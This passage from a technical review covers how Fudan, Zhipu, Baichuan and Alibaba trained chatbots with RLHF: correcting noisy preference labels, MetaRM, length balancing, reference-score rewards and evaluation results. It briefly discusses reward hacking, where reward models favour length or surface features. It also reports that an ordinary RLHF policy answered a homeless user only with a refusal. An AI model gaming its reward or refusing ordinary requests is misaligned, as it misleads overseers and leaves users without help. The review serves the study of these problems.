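With $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.8$, where the gap is about 1.4, and rises if the gap widens further. Training therefore doesn't push the reward model toward extreme confidence about a doubtful pair. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives label flipping.

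The adaptive margin, which builds on an idea from Meta's work on Llama 2, demands a wider gap where the preference is stronger:

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - \hat{\mu}).$$

If a pair has a strength of 2 and the current gap is 1.5, the loss is 0.97 with the margin and 0.20 without it, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. For a pair with negative strength, the margin weakens the push toward the original label but never reverses it, so it does not remove noise. Both papers print the margin outside the $\sigma$ function, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, but their explanation fits only the version shown here.

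In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues combined smoothing with the margin by using $\sigma(\hat{\mu})$ as the target probability for each pair. The loss is then lowest when the new reward model's gap equals the average gap of the original ten, so one model is trained to match an ensemble. Ensembles can reduce reward hacking by themselves, according to research that Miao and colleagues review. The Fudan team reports no PPO run against the average of its ten reward models, so some of this variant's gain may come from averaging rather than better labels.

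Without corrections, the reward model's validation accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps, roughly one pass through the data, and then fell. With label flipping or label smoothing, it stayed stable. The uncorrected reward model still had the highest peak accuracy on the original validation labels, but not on GPT-4's labels, and the team concluded that it was fitting noise. Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on noisy labels can therefore select the wrong one. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found a related mismatch in question answering, where moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones.

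### PPO without a KL penalty

The team then ran PPO against these reward models with no KL penalty. It had trained each reward model for only one pass, so the later fall in accuracy cannot explain the differences between runs. The KL divergence and the perplexity of the answers both shot up late in training and fluctuated with the uncorrected reward model and the one with only the margin. The divergence grew linearly and perplexity stayed fairly steady with the three reward models that used flipping or smoothing.

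Part I had called the penalty essential for long, stable training, and these runs qualify that claim. Wang and colleagues consider their result consistent with that of Anthropic, which used a penalty so light that it hardly mattered. But Anthropic used the kind of labels that the Fudan team considered too noisy, so clean data cannot explain why its runs were stable.

The penalty may still be necessary in longer runs. The Fudan runs lasted 2,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the PPO-max run in Part I, and a steady rise in divergence eventually takes the policy far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues, who ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty, point out that PPO's built-in limit on each update also slows this drift.

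Other researchers found that the penalty improved the reward itself. In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF runs without a penalty ended with an average reward of −2.86. A weight of 0.05, the same as in Part I, gave −2.84, and a weight of 0.2 gave the best result, −1.85. The paper attributes the poor results at low weights to unstable training. All the runs took their other settings from the best RLHF run, which may have favored that run's weight.

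### Safer answers, but hardly more helpful ones

The final test compared each new policy with one trained by ordinary RLHF. GPT-4 judged 100 prompts of each kind. The follow-up gives the exact numbers of wins, ties and losses for the new policies:

| Change to the reward model | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
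| Flipping only | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 |
| Flipping and margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 |
| Smoothing combined with margin | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

Correcting labels made a large difference on harmful prompts, while the margin alone helped much less. On helpfulness prompts, flipping labels alone won as often as it lost, and even the best result, 28 wins to 16 losses, could be due to chance. The margin was more useful for summaries, where the labels were less noisy.

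The team suggests that labels on harmful prompts were especially noisy, which would fit Anthropic's account of its confused crowdworkers. It also suspects that the reward model is hard to train for helpfulness and harmlessness together.

In one of the team's examples, a homeless user writes that they want to live in a Walmart. The policy trained with ordinary RLHF replies only that it is an AI and cannot answer, while the policy trained with smoothing and a margin advises against living in a store without permission and suggests local organizations that can help with shelter. The ordinary RLHF policy begins its answer to a question about Florida weapons law in much the same way as its reply to the homeless user. Bai and colleagues had wanted their own models to do more than refuse difficult requests.

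GPT-4 had also supplied the labels that supported the preference strength measure, so any bias in its judgements would have helped the method twice. But GPT-4 was not used to choose which labels to flip, and its judgements matched those of human annotators in 91% of evaluations, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (93%). The large gain on harmful prompts is therefore probably real.

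The evidence from general chatbot tests is weaker. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers out of 10, the score rose from 5.82 with ordinary RLHF to 6.32 with smoothing and margin. On Arena-Hard, the same policy won slightly more often than the ordinary one, but its answers were 14% longer, and judges such as GPT-4 may score longer answers higher.

### Keeping up with a changing policy

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can fail on the new kinds of answers that PPO keeps producing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) still describes this as a main cause of unreliable reward models. The Fudan group tried two remedies that need no new labels.

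One method was contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent different inputs more distinctly. The best version used SimCSE, in which the reward model processes each text twice, with different random parts of its network switched off. An extra loss then pulls the two representations of the same text together and pushes those of different texts apart. PPO runs against this reward model had steadier rewards without a KL penalty, and GPT-4 rated the resulting answers slightly better than those from ordinary RLHF.

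The more ambitious remedy was MetaRM, which adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers. In *MetaRM*, a separate paper on the method, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) show why this might help. They sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts at different stages of PPO and found that the reward model's scores for the two answers grew more alike as training went on, leaving PPO less to learn from.

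MetaRM repeats these steps while training the reward model:

1. Take a batch of human preference pairs, and a batch of prompts with several answers each from the current policy.
2. Measure how far apart the reward model scores the policy's answers to the same prompt.
3. Adjust the reward model's parameters temporarily to push those scores further apart.
4. Compute the usual loss on the human pairs with the adjusted parameters, and use its gradient to update the original parameters.

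For $k$ answers $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ to a prompt, the measure in step 2 is

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\left(\left|r(x,s_i) - r(x,s_j)\right|\right).$$

The reward model therefore learns most from the human preference pairs that also help it distinguish between the new answers. PPO then trains the policy against the updated reward model, and the new policy generates the answers for the next round.

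The measure $J$ uses absolute differences, so it rises as two scores move apart, no matter which answer scores higher. It rises fastest when the scores are close, even if the answers are equally good. Only the old human pairs show which answer is better. MetaRM can therefore widen the gaps between the reward model's scores, but if the reward model overrates a new kind of answer, the new data can't correct the error.

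Human judges nevertheless saw clear improvement over the first rounds. They preferred the policy's answers to the SFT model's in these percentages of comparisons:

| Round | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

The dialogue results peaked in the third round and the summary results in the fourth. The later declines are small enough to be due to chance. But in the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while perplexity rose and then fell slightly, which the team took as a hint that the reward was no longer reliable.

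Against ordinary PPO, the best MetaRM policy won 67% of human comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 5%. On harmful prompts, it won 58% and lost 18%. The gain in helpfulness was much larger than the gain from label correction. These results probably overstate MetaRM's advantage, because the team compared only its best round with the other methods. The MetaRM runs also used clipped rewards and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, so they don't show that PPO can work without such limits.

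Anthropic had addressed the same problem by collecting new comparisons every week. Even so, its updated reward model judged 74% of the early comparisons correctly, but only 67% of those between answers from its newest policies, because better answers are harder to tell apart. MetaRM needs no new labels, but neither paper compares it with a reward model trained on them.

### Later tests of the approach

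In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including Fudan's preference strength. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The model trained on uncleaned HH-RLHF data scored 6.00. Removing the pairs with the lowest strength raised the score to 6.33, but flipping their labels lowered it to 5.25. Removal raised the score slightly on two of the three other datasets and lowered it on the third.

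A majority vote of six publicly available reward models worked much better as a filter. Removing every pair the majority voted against gave a score of 7.29 on HH-RLHF. Yeh and Li attribute this to the models' diversity. Reward models from different sources are less likely to share one dataset's errors than ten trained on the same pairs.

To understand why flipping did poorly, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Many had vague prompts that led to two generic or invented answers, so the model wouldn't have learned much from either label. Some of the original labels were correct, so flipping made them wrong.

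*RLTHF* (2025) reports the opposite result for flipping. DPO improved the model more after researchers flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels with negative scores than it did with the original labels. Whether flipping helps thus seems to depend on the setup. Both studies used DPO, so neither tested whether corrected labels make PPO more stable.

Newer methods try either to avoid a firm decision about each label or to base it on better evidence. *DORM* (2025) weights each pair by the models' uncertainty and disagreement, then adjusts the weights to improve validation results. A 12-billion-parameter reward model trained this way on only 50,000 examples scored 90.5% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. *CleanRM* (2026) corrects a larger noisy set of feedback using a small clean set, which the Fudan method lacked.

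Tests of these methods often use artificial errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, flips randomly chosen labels. Real errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which calls learning from such data an open challenge. The Fudan team had already tried standard methods for noisy labels and found them unsuitable, because those methods usually assume errors are equally likely across the data.

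A reward model can also learn the wrong features from correct labels. Miao and colleagues trace reward hacking to features that merely accompany good answers, such as length. When the Fudan team trained a reward model only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, whose labels were mostly right, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. The team concluded that the model had learned surface patterns. Miao and colleagues expect reward models to remain imperfect, so they still restrain the policy during PPO. They consider the usual token-by-token KL penalty too restrictive and instead penalize answers whose internal representations in the reward model are unusual.

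## How did Zhipu train ChatGLM on human preferences?

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops its models with Tsinghua University, trained later versions of its ChatGLM chatbot with PPO, using a reward model fitted to about 222,000 human comparisons. The pipeline stayed close to OpenAI's, with several additions for a chatbot that the public was already using. The only detailed account dates from April 2024 and doesn't cover the first model, which made ChatGLM famous. When that model came out in March 2023, its developers claimed to have used RLHF but gave no details, and they later wrote that they had relied mostly on SFT.

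### The claim of March 2023

On 14 March 2023, Zhipu put a chatbot with 130 billion parameters online and released a small version, ChatGLM-6B, for anyone to download. The small model needed only 6 gigabytes of graphics memory when its weights were compressed, so people could run it at home. It had been downloaded two million times by late May, according to Dong's *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (2023), a set of lecture slides from Tsinghua.

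The Tsinghua group, which publishes its models under the name THUDM, described the training in one sentence of the model card, *ChatGLM-6B*. It wrote that it had supplemented pre-training on about a trillion tokens with "supervised fine-tuning, feedback bootstrap, and reinforcement learning with human feedback". An early Chinese version of the card has the same list, and the group kept the list when it edited the card after releasing a successor. The card doesn't give the number of comparisons, name an algorithm, or explain "feedback bootstrap" (反馈自助), which is not a standard term.

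According to the English text, ChatGLM-6B uses technology similar to ChatGPT's, but according to the Chinese text it uses the same technology as ChatGLM, Zhipu's own larger model. The English version may therefore have misled readers about how much the developers were claiming.

In the May slides, Dong labeled both models "SFT + RLHF". The slides explain at length how the team kept the pre-training of its 130-billion-parameter model stable, but not how it did RLHF.

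A year later, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked back on this period in *ChatGLM*, a report on the whole family of models. ChatGPT had motivated them to try both SFT and RLHF. Before the March release, they wrote their own prompts and answers for SFT but were only "starting to examine how to effectively apply RLHF". They describe the extra training of ChatGLM-6B as mostly SFT.

Both accounts can be true if the team added a little reinforcement learning on top of SFT. But nothing the team published shows that the March 2023 model went through a full pipeline like InstructGPT's. The model card for its June successor, *ChatGLM2-6B*, mentions only "human preference alignment training", which could mean PPO or something simpler.

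Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) finally described a complete pipeline in *ChatGLM-RLHF* and tested it on ChatGLM3-6B and a ChatGLM model with 32 billion parameters. ChatGLM3-6B belongs to the third generation, whose base model Zeng and colleagues date to 27 October 2023. Zhipu pre-trained the second and third generations from scratch rather than training the March model further. Developers wrote most of the first generation's alignment examples themselves, while later models also learned from data that Zhipu acquired from other companies and organizations. The paper is therefore good evidence of what Zhipu did by the end of its first year of work on RLHF, but not of how it trained the original ChatGLM-6B.

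### Choosing prompts and comparing answers

Hou and colleagues collected prompts that reflected real uses of a chatbot. They sorted the possible purposes of a request into categories and made sure each category had enough prompts. A classifier then checked whether each prompt had a clear intention, made sense and could be answered by a model. It accepts a request for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of 5,000. It rejects "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" because that isn't a request, and a question about tomorrow's winning lottery number because no model could know the answer. Simple rules removed prompts that were too short.

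For each comparison, an annotator saw a prompt and two answers and chose the better one overall, considering both helpfulness and safety. A helpful answer had to meet every requirement in the prompt, give accurate information and be consistent. It also had to be fluent, and annotators could mark an answer down for mixing Chinese and English. Mixed-language answers were a problem for Zhipu's bilingual models, and Zeng and colleagues list them among the faults that RLHF helped to reduce in GLM-4, the model that followed ChatGLM3.

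Hou and colleagues then removed ties and cycles from the data. A cycle occurs when annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward model can satisfy all three judgements, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

The paper is inconsistent about where the answers came from. According to the introduction, annotators compared two answers from Zhipu's own SFT model, but in the data section the answers came from various chat models with different sampling settings. This matters because, as with MOSS, a reward model trained on answers from different models may poorly rank answers from a single policy.

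Zhipu's final dataset held 221,866 comparisons, more than five times the 39,000 Chinese pairs in Fudan's PPO study and more than Anthropic had described in 2022. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a large set of Chinese comparisons. The conversations in Zhipu's dataset averaged 2.4 turns, and the answers averaged 268 tokens.

### Two corrections to the reward model

Zhipu started the reward model as a copy of the SFT model and trained it with the same pairwise loss that OpenAI used. Hou and colleagues worried that it would learn to reward length, because people tend to prefer long, well-structured answers. The Fudan group had already seen a Chinese reward model give higher scores to long answers full of invented facts.

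Zhipu's solution was to balance the data. The team grouped the answer pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each bucket so that the longer answer won in half the pairs.

In an invented example, a bucket holds 1,000 pairs whose answers differ in length by 100 to 150 tokens. If the longer answer won in 620 pairs and the shorter one in 380, a reward model could be right 62% of the time by always choosing the longer answer. One way to balance the bucket is to drop 240 of the 620 pairs. Choosing by length would then be right only half the time, so the reward model would have to learn some other difference between the answers.

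Balancing works better with narrower buckets, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. In this bucket, the pairs won by the longer answer might mostly differ by 140 tokens and the others by 110, so the difference in length would still help predict which answer won. They don't report how accurate the reward model was without balancing, so it is unclear how much the method helped. Balancing could also remove some useful information, since people sometimes prefer longer answers because they are more complete.

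The other correction concerns the size of the scores. During training, the distribution of scores fluctuated a great deal, which the team took as a sign of instability. The pairwise loss allows this because it ignores the overall level of the scores. The team therefore added a penalty on the scores themselves:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = r(x,y_w)^2 + r(x,y_l)^2.$$

The penalty is 4.25 for scores of 2.0 and 0.5 but 254.25 for scores of 12.0 and 10.5, so training pulls the scores toward zero. OpenAI had also centered its scores, but only by shifting them all by the same amount.

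The penalty also discourages wide gaps between scores. If it had the same weight as the pairwise loss, the best gap for a single pair would be about 0.4, which corresponds to only 60% confidence in the annotator's choice. Hou and colleagues don't give the weight they used, but it was probably smaller.

### Rewarding improvement over a reference answer

Before running PPO, the team had the policy write several answers to each prompt and scored them with the reward model. They removed a prompt if its scores were too similar for PPO to learn much from it. A drawback is that the filter depends on how well the reward model can tell answers apart. It could remove a mathematics prompt with both right and wrong answers if they all received similar scores.

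The remaining prompts covered very different tasks, and the reward model's scores varied widely between them. A high score could mean that the answer was good, or just that the reward model gave high scores to that kind of task. Zhipu's solution was to generate one reference answer to each prompt before training and subtract its score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

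For example, the policy might write a poem that scores 4.0, where the reference poem scored 3.5. On a mathematics problem, its answer might score 1.0 and the reference answer −0.5. Subtracting the reference scores gives the poem a reward of 0.5 and the mathematics answer 1.5, before the KL penalty. The policy gets more credit for the mathematics answer because it improved more on its reference, even though the poem's raw score is much higher.

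Subtracting the reference answer's reward suits a reward model trained only on pairs, because the pairwise loss teaches it to compare two answers to the same prompt, not answers to different prompts, such as a poem and a calculation. At the start of PPO, the policy's answers and the reference answers come from almost the same model, so the rewards begin near zero. Hou and colleagues found that they then didn't need to normalize rewards or advantages. The Fudan group's normalization and clipping, by contrast, left the differences in reward between tasks in place. GRPO, like subtraction, removes these differences, but it compares new answers with one another instead of with a fixed reference.

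The subtraction doesn't change which policy is best. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, it divides the value for every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The method can therefore make learning smoother, mainly because the critic no longer has to learn which prompts bring high scores, but it can't help if the reward model ranks two answers to the same prompt wrongly.

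The paper's test of the method is hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model with and without the subtraction, keeping the other settings the same, and the reward improved similarly in both runs. They report that the run with subtraction was steadier because its reward started near zero, and that the loss curve also showed this.

They then write that, "as expected", KL divergence rose much less in the run *without* the subtraction, so this policy drifted less from the SFT model. This contradicts their argument that the subtraction makes training more stable. The words "as expected" suggest that they mixed up the two runs in that sentence. If they didn't, their method caused more drift for about the same gain in reward. Either way, the published text doesn't show that subtracting a reference score keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They also didn't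 compare the quality of the answers from the two runs.

### What the model forgot

PPO damaged some abilities that Zhipu's customers relied on. When asked "who are you?", the chatbot called itself ChatGLM after SFT but "an AI assistant" after RLHF. It also began to produce invalid JSON. Programs use this format to exchange data, and a single missing bracket can make the whole output unreadable to them. Zhipu had promoted ChatGLM's ability to write JSON early on, and Dong included a screenshot from March 2023 in which the model extracts events from a text in this format.

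Hou and colleagues suggest that the RLHF prompts differed from the SFT data, or that the reward model failed to capture such details. Both explanations are plausible. A reward model trained on general preferences can give a high score to a polite answer that calls the chatbot "an AI assistant", or to JSON with a missing bracket. The KL penalty offers limited protection because it applies only to answers the policy generates during PPO. If few PPO prompts are about the chatbot's identity, the penalty does little to keep its answers to such questions from changing.

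The team's solution was to continue some SFT during PPO. At each step, it also trained the policy on a small number of human-written answers $D_S$ for particular tasks, by adding to the loss the term

$$-\beta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_S} \log \pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x).$$

If the policy gives the word "ChatGLM" a probability of 0.95 at the right place in such an answer, that word adds about 0.05 to the sum. If the probability has fallen to 0.05, the word adds about 3.0, and training pushes the probability back up. This loss corrects individual words, whereas the reward model gives one score to the whole answer.

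OpenAI's pre-training term for InstructGPT worked in the same way, but it used ordinary text, which would hardly have taught a chatbot its own name. Zhipu's choice of data fits the problem better. Hou and colleagues don't report how often the chatbot gave the wrong name or invalid JSON before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The extra loss may also have been temporary. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often add constraints beyond the KL penalty to stabilize an experiment and then do without them in the next version.

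### Dividing the work between processors

PPO on the 32-billion-parameter model took two to three days on 8 to 16 servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte A100 processors. Under the memory assumptions used earlier for InstructGPT, four models of this size need about 1,150 gigabytes, nearly twice what one of these servers holds. Zhipu therefore had to divide each model across processors, and the best way to divide a model for SFT was a poor choice for PPO.

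Zhipu combined three kinds of parallelism for pre-training and SFT. Data parallelism gives different examples to different groups of processors. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer, so several processors work on the same layer at once. Pipeline parallelism gives each processor a different set of layers, and each processor passes its results to the next.

A pipeline works well in SFT because the whole text is known in advance, so the team can keep every processor busy with a different part of the batch. In PPO, the policy has to write the text first, and it can't begin the next token until the current one has passed through every layer. With four stages and only one batch in progress, each processor would be idle three quarters of the time. An answer requires hundreds or thousands of these passes, and Hou and colleagues report that generating answers generally takes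 more than 80% of PPO's training time.

They therefore dropped pipeline parallelism for PPO and used only the other two. The disadvantage of tensor parallelism is that processors must exchange results constantly. According to Dong, the team kept each tensor-parallel group within a single machine when it pre-trained its 130-billion-parameter model.

Zhipu also tried DPO, which avoids the problem because it learns from answers generated in advance and can use all three methods. For each pair, DPO minimizes

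$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely, compared with the SFT model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of the first and halved that of the second, the loss is 0.63.

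Even with DPO, Hou and colleagues used a reward model to choose pairs of answers with different scores. This let them produce new training pairs without asking annotators to judge each one, but the reward model's mistakes could carry over into DPO training.

### How much the chatbot improved

For the human evaluation, annotators compared the 32-billion-parameter model before and after PPO on 400 Chinese instructions, 50 for each of eight kinds of task. Two people judged each pair of responses and could freely call a tie, so that a win would mean a clear difference.

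| Task | PPO wins | Ties | SFT wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Role play | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Extracting meaning | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Multilingual | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% |
| All tasks | 30% | 55% | 15% |

Hou and colleagues summarize this result as "15% more wins", meaning the difference of 15 percentage points between the PPO model's wins (30%) and losses (15%). The PPO model won twice as often as it lost, which is very unlikely to be chance with 400 instructions, although the annotators saw no clear difference more than half the time.

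PPO helped most with writing and role play and hardly at all with mathematics, where its win rate of 16% and loss rate of 14% amount to 8 wins and 7 losses. The improvement in programming surprised the team because its reward model had trouble finding errors in code. But the programming prompts mostly asked for practical advice, such as how to set up the Anaconda software on Linux, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned to write better code.

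The automatic evaluation used AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended Chinese questions. Zeng and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that their own team developed. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10 with the help of a reference answer. These are the overall scores and six of the eight categories:

| Category | 6B SFT | 6B PPO | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.58 | 4.90 | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |
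| Writing | 6.72 | 7.13 | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Open questions | 6.55 | 6.84 | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 |
| Role play | 6.34 | 6.16 | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 |
| Professional knowledge | 4.80 | 5.93 | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| Mathematics | 2.71 | 3.57 | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
| Logic | 4.02 | 3.90 | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the reward model is better suited to creative tasks than to reasoning, because human preferences depend more on style and format than on careful thought. The human evaluation supports this, but the AlignBench scores are less clear. At 32 billion parameters, PPO raised the logic score by more than the writing score. At 6 billion, the largest gains were in professional knowledge and mathematics, and the role-play score fell. The explanation may still hold for the larger model's mathematics, which didn't improve in either test.

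PPO scored 0.07 higher than DPO in the paper, but that difference is too small to show which is better. If two models' scores on the same question typically differ by 2 points, chance alone could easily produce an average gap of 0.08 over 683 questions. PPO's improvement of 0.38 over SFT is much more convincing. DPO achieved most of that improvement with a simpler training process, which would have appealed to groups with fewer processors than Zhipu.

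The 32-billion-parameter model scored well even before preference training. Its SFT version got 6.37, compared with 6.08 for gpt-3.5-turbo, although the gpt-3.5-turbo score comes from an earlier evaluation with different sampling settings. Zeng and colleagues similarly write that SFT accounted for most of GLM-4's alignment with human preferences, and that RLHF helped with remaining problems such as safety and coherence over several turns.

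### Were the answers better or just longer?

Since GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, Hou and colleagues also measured length. The 32-billion-parameter model's answers were 306 tokens long after SFT, 380 after PPO and 411 after DPO. The PPO and DPO answers were thus 24% and 34% longer than the SFT answers, slightly more than the paper reports. The team accepts that length may explain part of the higher scores for creative writing. Balancing the reward model's data evidently did not stop the policy from writing longer answers.

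DPO made the 6-billion-parameter model's answers 67% longer, but PPO made them 7% shorter, reducing them from 255 tokens to 237. Hou and colleagues write that all the models gave longer answers than the SFT model, so either that sentence or the number in their table is wrong. If the number is right, it is the paper's best evidence that PPO's gains did not come only from longer answers, because this model's AlignBench score rose from 4.58 to 4.90 while its answers got shorter.

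### A reward model that was often wrong

On a test set of carefully checked human comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people 65% of the time and the 6-billion-parameter one 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on the training data, the larger model reached only 68%, so many of the comparisons must have been difficult or inconsistent. Hou and colleagues argue that their results are comparable to the figure of about 64% that Meta reported for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model, even though the test sets differ. That is doubtful because, as with MOSS, accuracy depends heavily on how close the answers are.

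PPO can still learn from such a reward model because it averages over many answers. If each judgement were right 65% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of 100 judgements would be right more than 99% of the time. But real errors are not independent. A reward model that can't follow a proof will repeat the same kind of mistake across mathematics problems, and averaging won't remove it. This would explain why a reward model that was wrong about a third of the time improved the chatbot's writing but did almost nothing for the larger model's mathematics.

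## How did Baichuan and other Chinese developers use RLHF in 2023?

Baichuan trained both of its Baichuan 2 chat models, released in September 2023, with a reward model and PPO, following the InstructGPT recipe closely. Alibaba, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shenzhen institute IDEA and a group at Peking University also used PPO that year, but they published very different amounts of evidence. The Peking group compared its models in detail with the models it started from, Alibaba did so briefly, and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote one sentence about what RLHF had achieved.

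### Baichuan's reward model

*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, Baichuan collected more than 100,000 examples. Labelers classified the prompts under helpfulness or harmlessness, using principles similar to those of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A senior annotator checked a sample of each labeling group's work and rejected the whole batch if the sample fell short.

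Baichuan sorted all prompts for its reward model into 6 broad categories, 30 narrower ones and more than 200 specific ones. The team wanted to cover everything users might ask for, with enough variety within each category for the model to handle new prompts. It then trained the model with InstructGPT's pairwise loss.

All the answers came from Baichuan 2 models of different sizes and at different stages of training. Some of these models had already been through PPO, so Baichuan must have run PPO at least once before it finished collecting comparisons. The team also tried answers from open datasets and other companies' models, but these did not make the reward model more accurate, though Yang and colleagues give no figures. If the test pairs also came from Baichuan's models, the result makes sense, because another company's chatbot makes different mistakes. Using only Baichuan's answers also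 suits PPO, in which the reward model scores only a Baichuan model. The MOSS team had instead paired answers from six models of very different ability.

Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the reward model's accuracy on test pairs depended heavily on this gap:

| Annotators' view of the preferred answer | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 54.5% |
| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
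| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Significantly better | 81.5% |

Yang and colleagues note that Meta had seen the same pattern with Llama 2. They don't report how many pairs fell into each group. If the groups were the same size, the overall accuracy would be 69%, close to what OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT.

The pattern suggests that PPO gets its most reliable guidance early on, when the policy still writes both good and bad answers to the same prompt and the reward model usually ranks them correctly. As bad answers become rare, more of the differences that PPO learns from are small, and the reward model judges those little better than chance. If its errors were independent, a majority of five judgements at 81.5% accuracy would be right about 95% of the time. At 54.5% accuracy, reaching the same reliability would take about 330 judgements.

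Low accuracy on close pairs isn't always harmful. When annotators are unsure, their labels are nearly arbitrary, and misranking two equally good answers matters little unless the reward model scores them far apart. Baichuan's accuracy figures don't measure these score gaps, which is another reason to agree with Zheng and colleagues that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model.

### Baichuan's PPO stage

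Baichuan used the usual four models. It trained the critic alone for 20 steps, a precaution the Fudan group had recommended in July, and then updated the critic and the policy together. All the chat models went through 350 iterations, with a KL penalty that weakened during the run. Yang and colleagues don't explain why they stopped at 350 or how many answers each iteration used.

Baichuan's report is a good source on how it did RLHF, but has little evidence of how much PPO helped. Most of its benchmarks test the base models, before any chat training. Baichuan did find that safety training made the model much more harmless and left helpfulness about the same. But that training combined red-teaming data, DPO and PPO, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of PPO.

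It is unclear whether Baichuan's first chat model, Baichuan-13B-Chat, used RLHF. The company's first release, Baichuan-7B in June 2023, was a base model with no chat training. A 13-billion-parameter model and its chat version followed in July. The evidence for RLHF at Baichuan begins in September 2023 with Yang and colleagues, who describe it only for the second generation. They write that Baichuan 2 "introduces the alignment procedure", which may mean that the procedure was new.

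### Who else used RLHF?

Sun and colleagues' paper on MOSS includes a convenient but unreliable table of open models from the first eight months after ChatGPT. It lists InternLM's chat training as unknown, although Shanghai AI Laboratory had described all three stages in June 2023. It dates Qwen to 11 April 2023 and lists it as trained with PPO, but the account of that training comes from a report Alibaba published in September. The table also includes Qwen twice and omits IDEA's Ziya.

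The developers' own publications give a clearer picture:

| Model | Preference training | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM, 6B and 32B (Zhipu) | PPO and DPO | Comparisons with SFT by GPT-4 and, for the 32B model, by people |
| Beaver, 7B (Peking University) | PPO with two scoring models | Comparisons with SFT by people and GPT-4 |
| Qwen, 14B (Alibaba) | PPO | Comparison with SFT by people, shown as a chart |
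| Baichuan 2, 7B and 13B | PPO | Reward model accuracy; safety training as a whole |
| InternLM, 104B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | PPO, in outline | One sentence, no figures |
| Ziya, 13B (IDEA) | PPO and other methods, in outline | No figures that isolate it |
| ChatGLM-6B, March 2023 (Zhipu) | RLHF, named only | None |
| MOSS, April 2023 (Fudan) | None, SFT only | – |

Like MOSS, Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B stopped at SFT. Yang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline, describe it as LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT generated.

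### Alibaba's Qwen

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that Alibaba added RLHF because supervised fine-tuning tends to overfit and may limit a model's creativity and generalization. Alibaba trained its reward model first on a very large set of ordinary-quality comparisons, then on a better set labeled by its own annotators.

The method, preference model pre-training, came from Anthropic. Askell and colleagues had used public data for the first stage, including Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, where votes or edits show which text people preferred. This reduced the number of human comparisons they needed later. The Qwen team doesn't disclose the source of its own pre-training comparisons.

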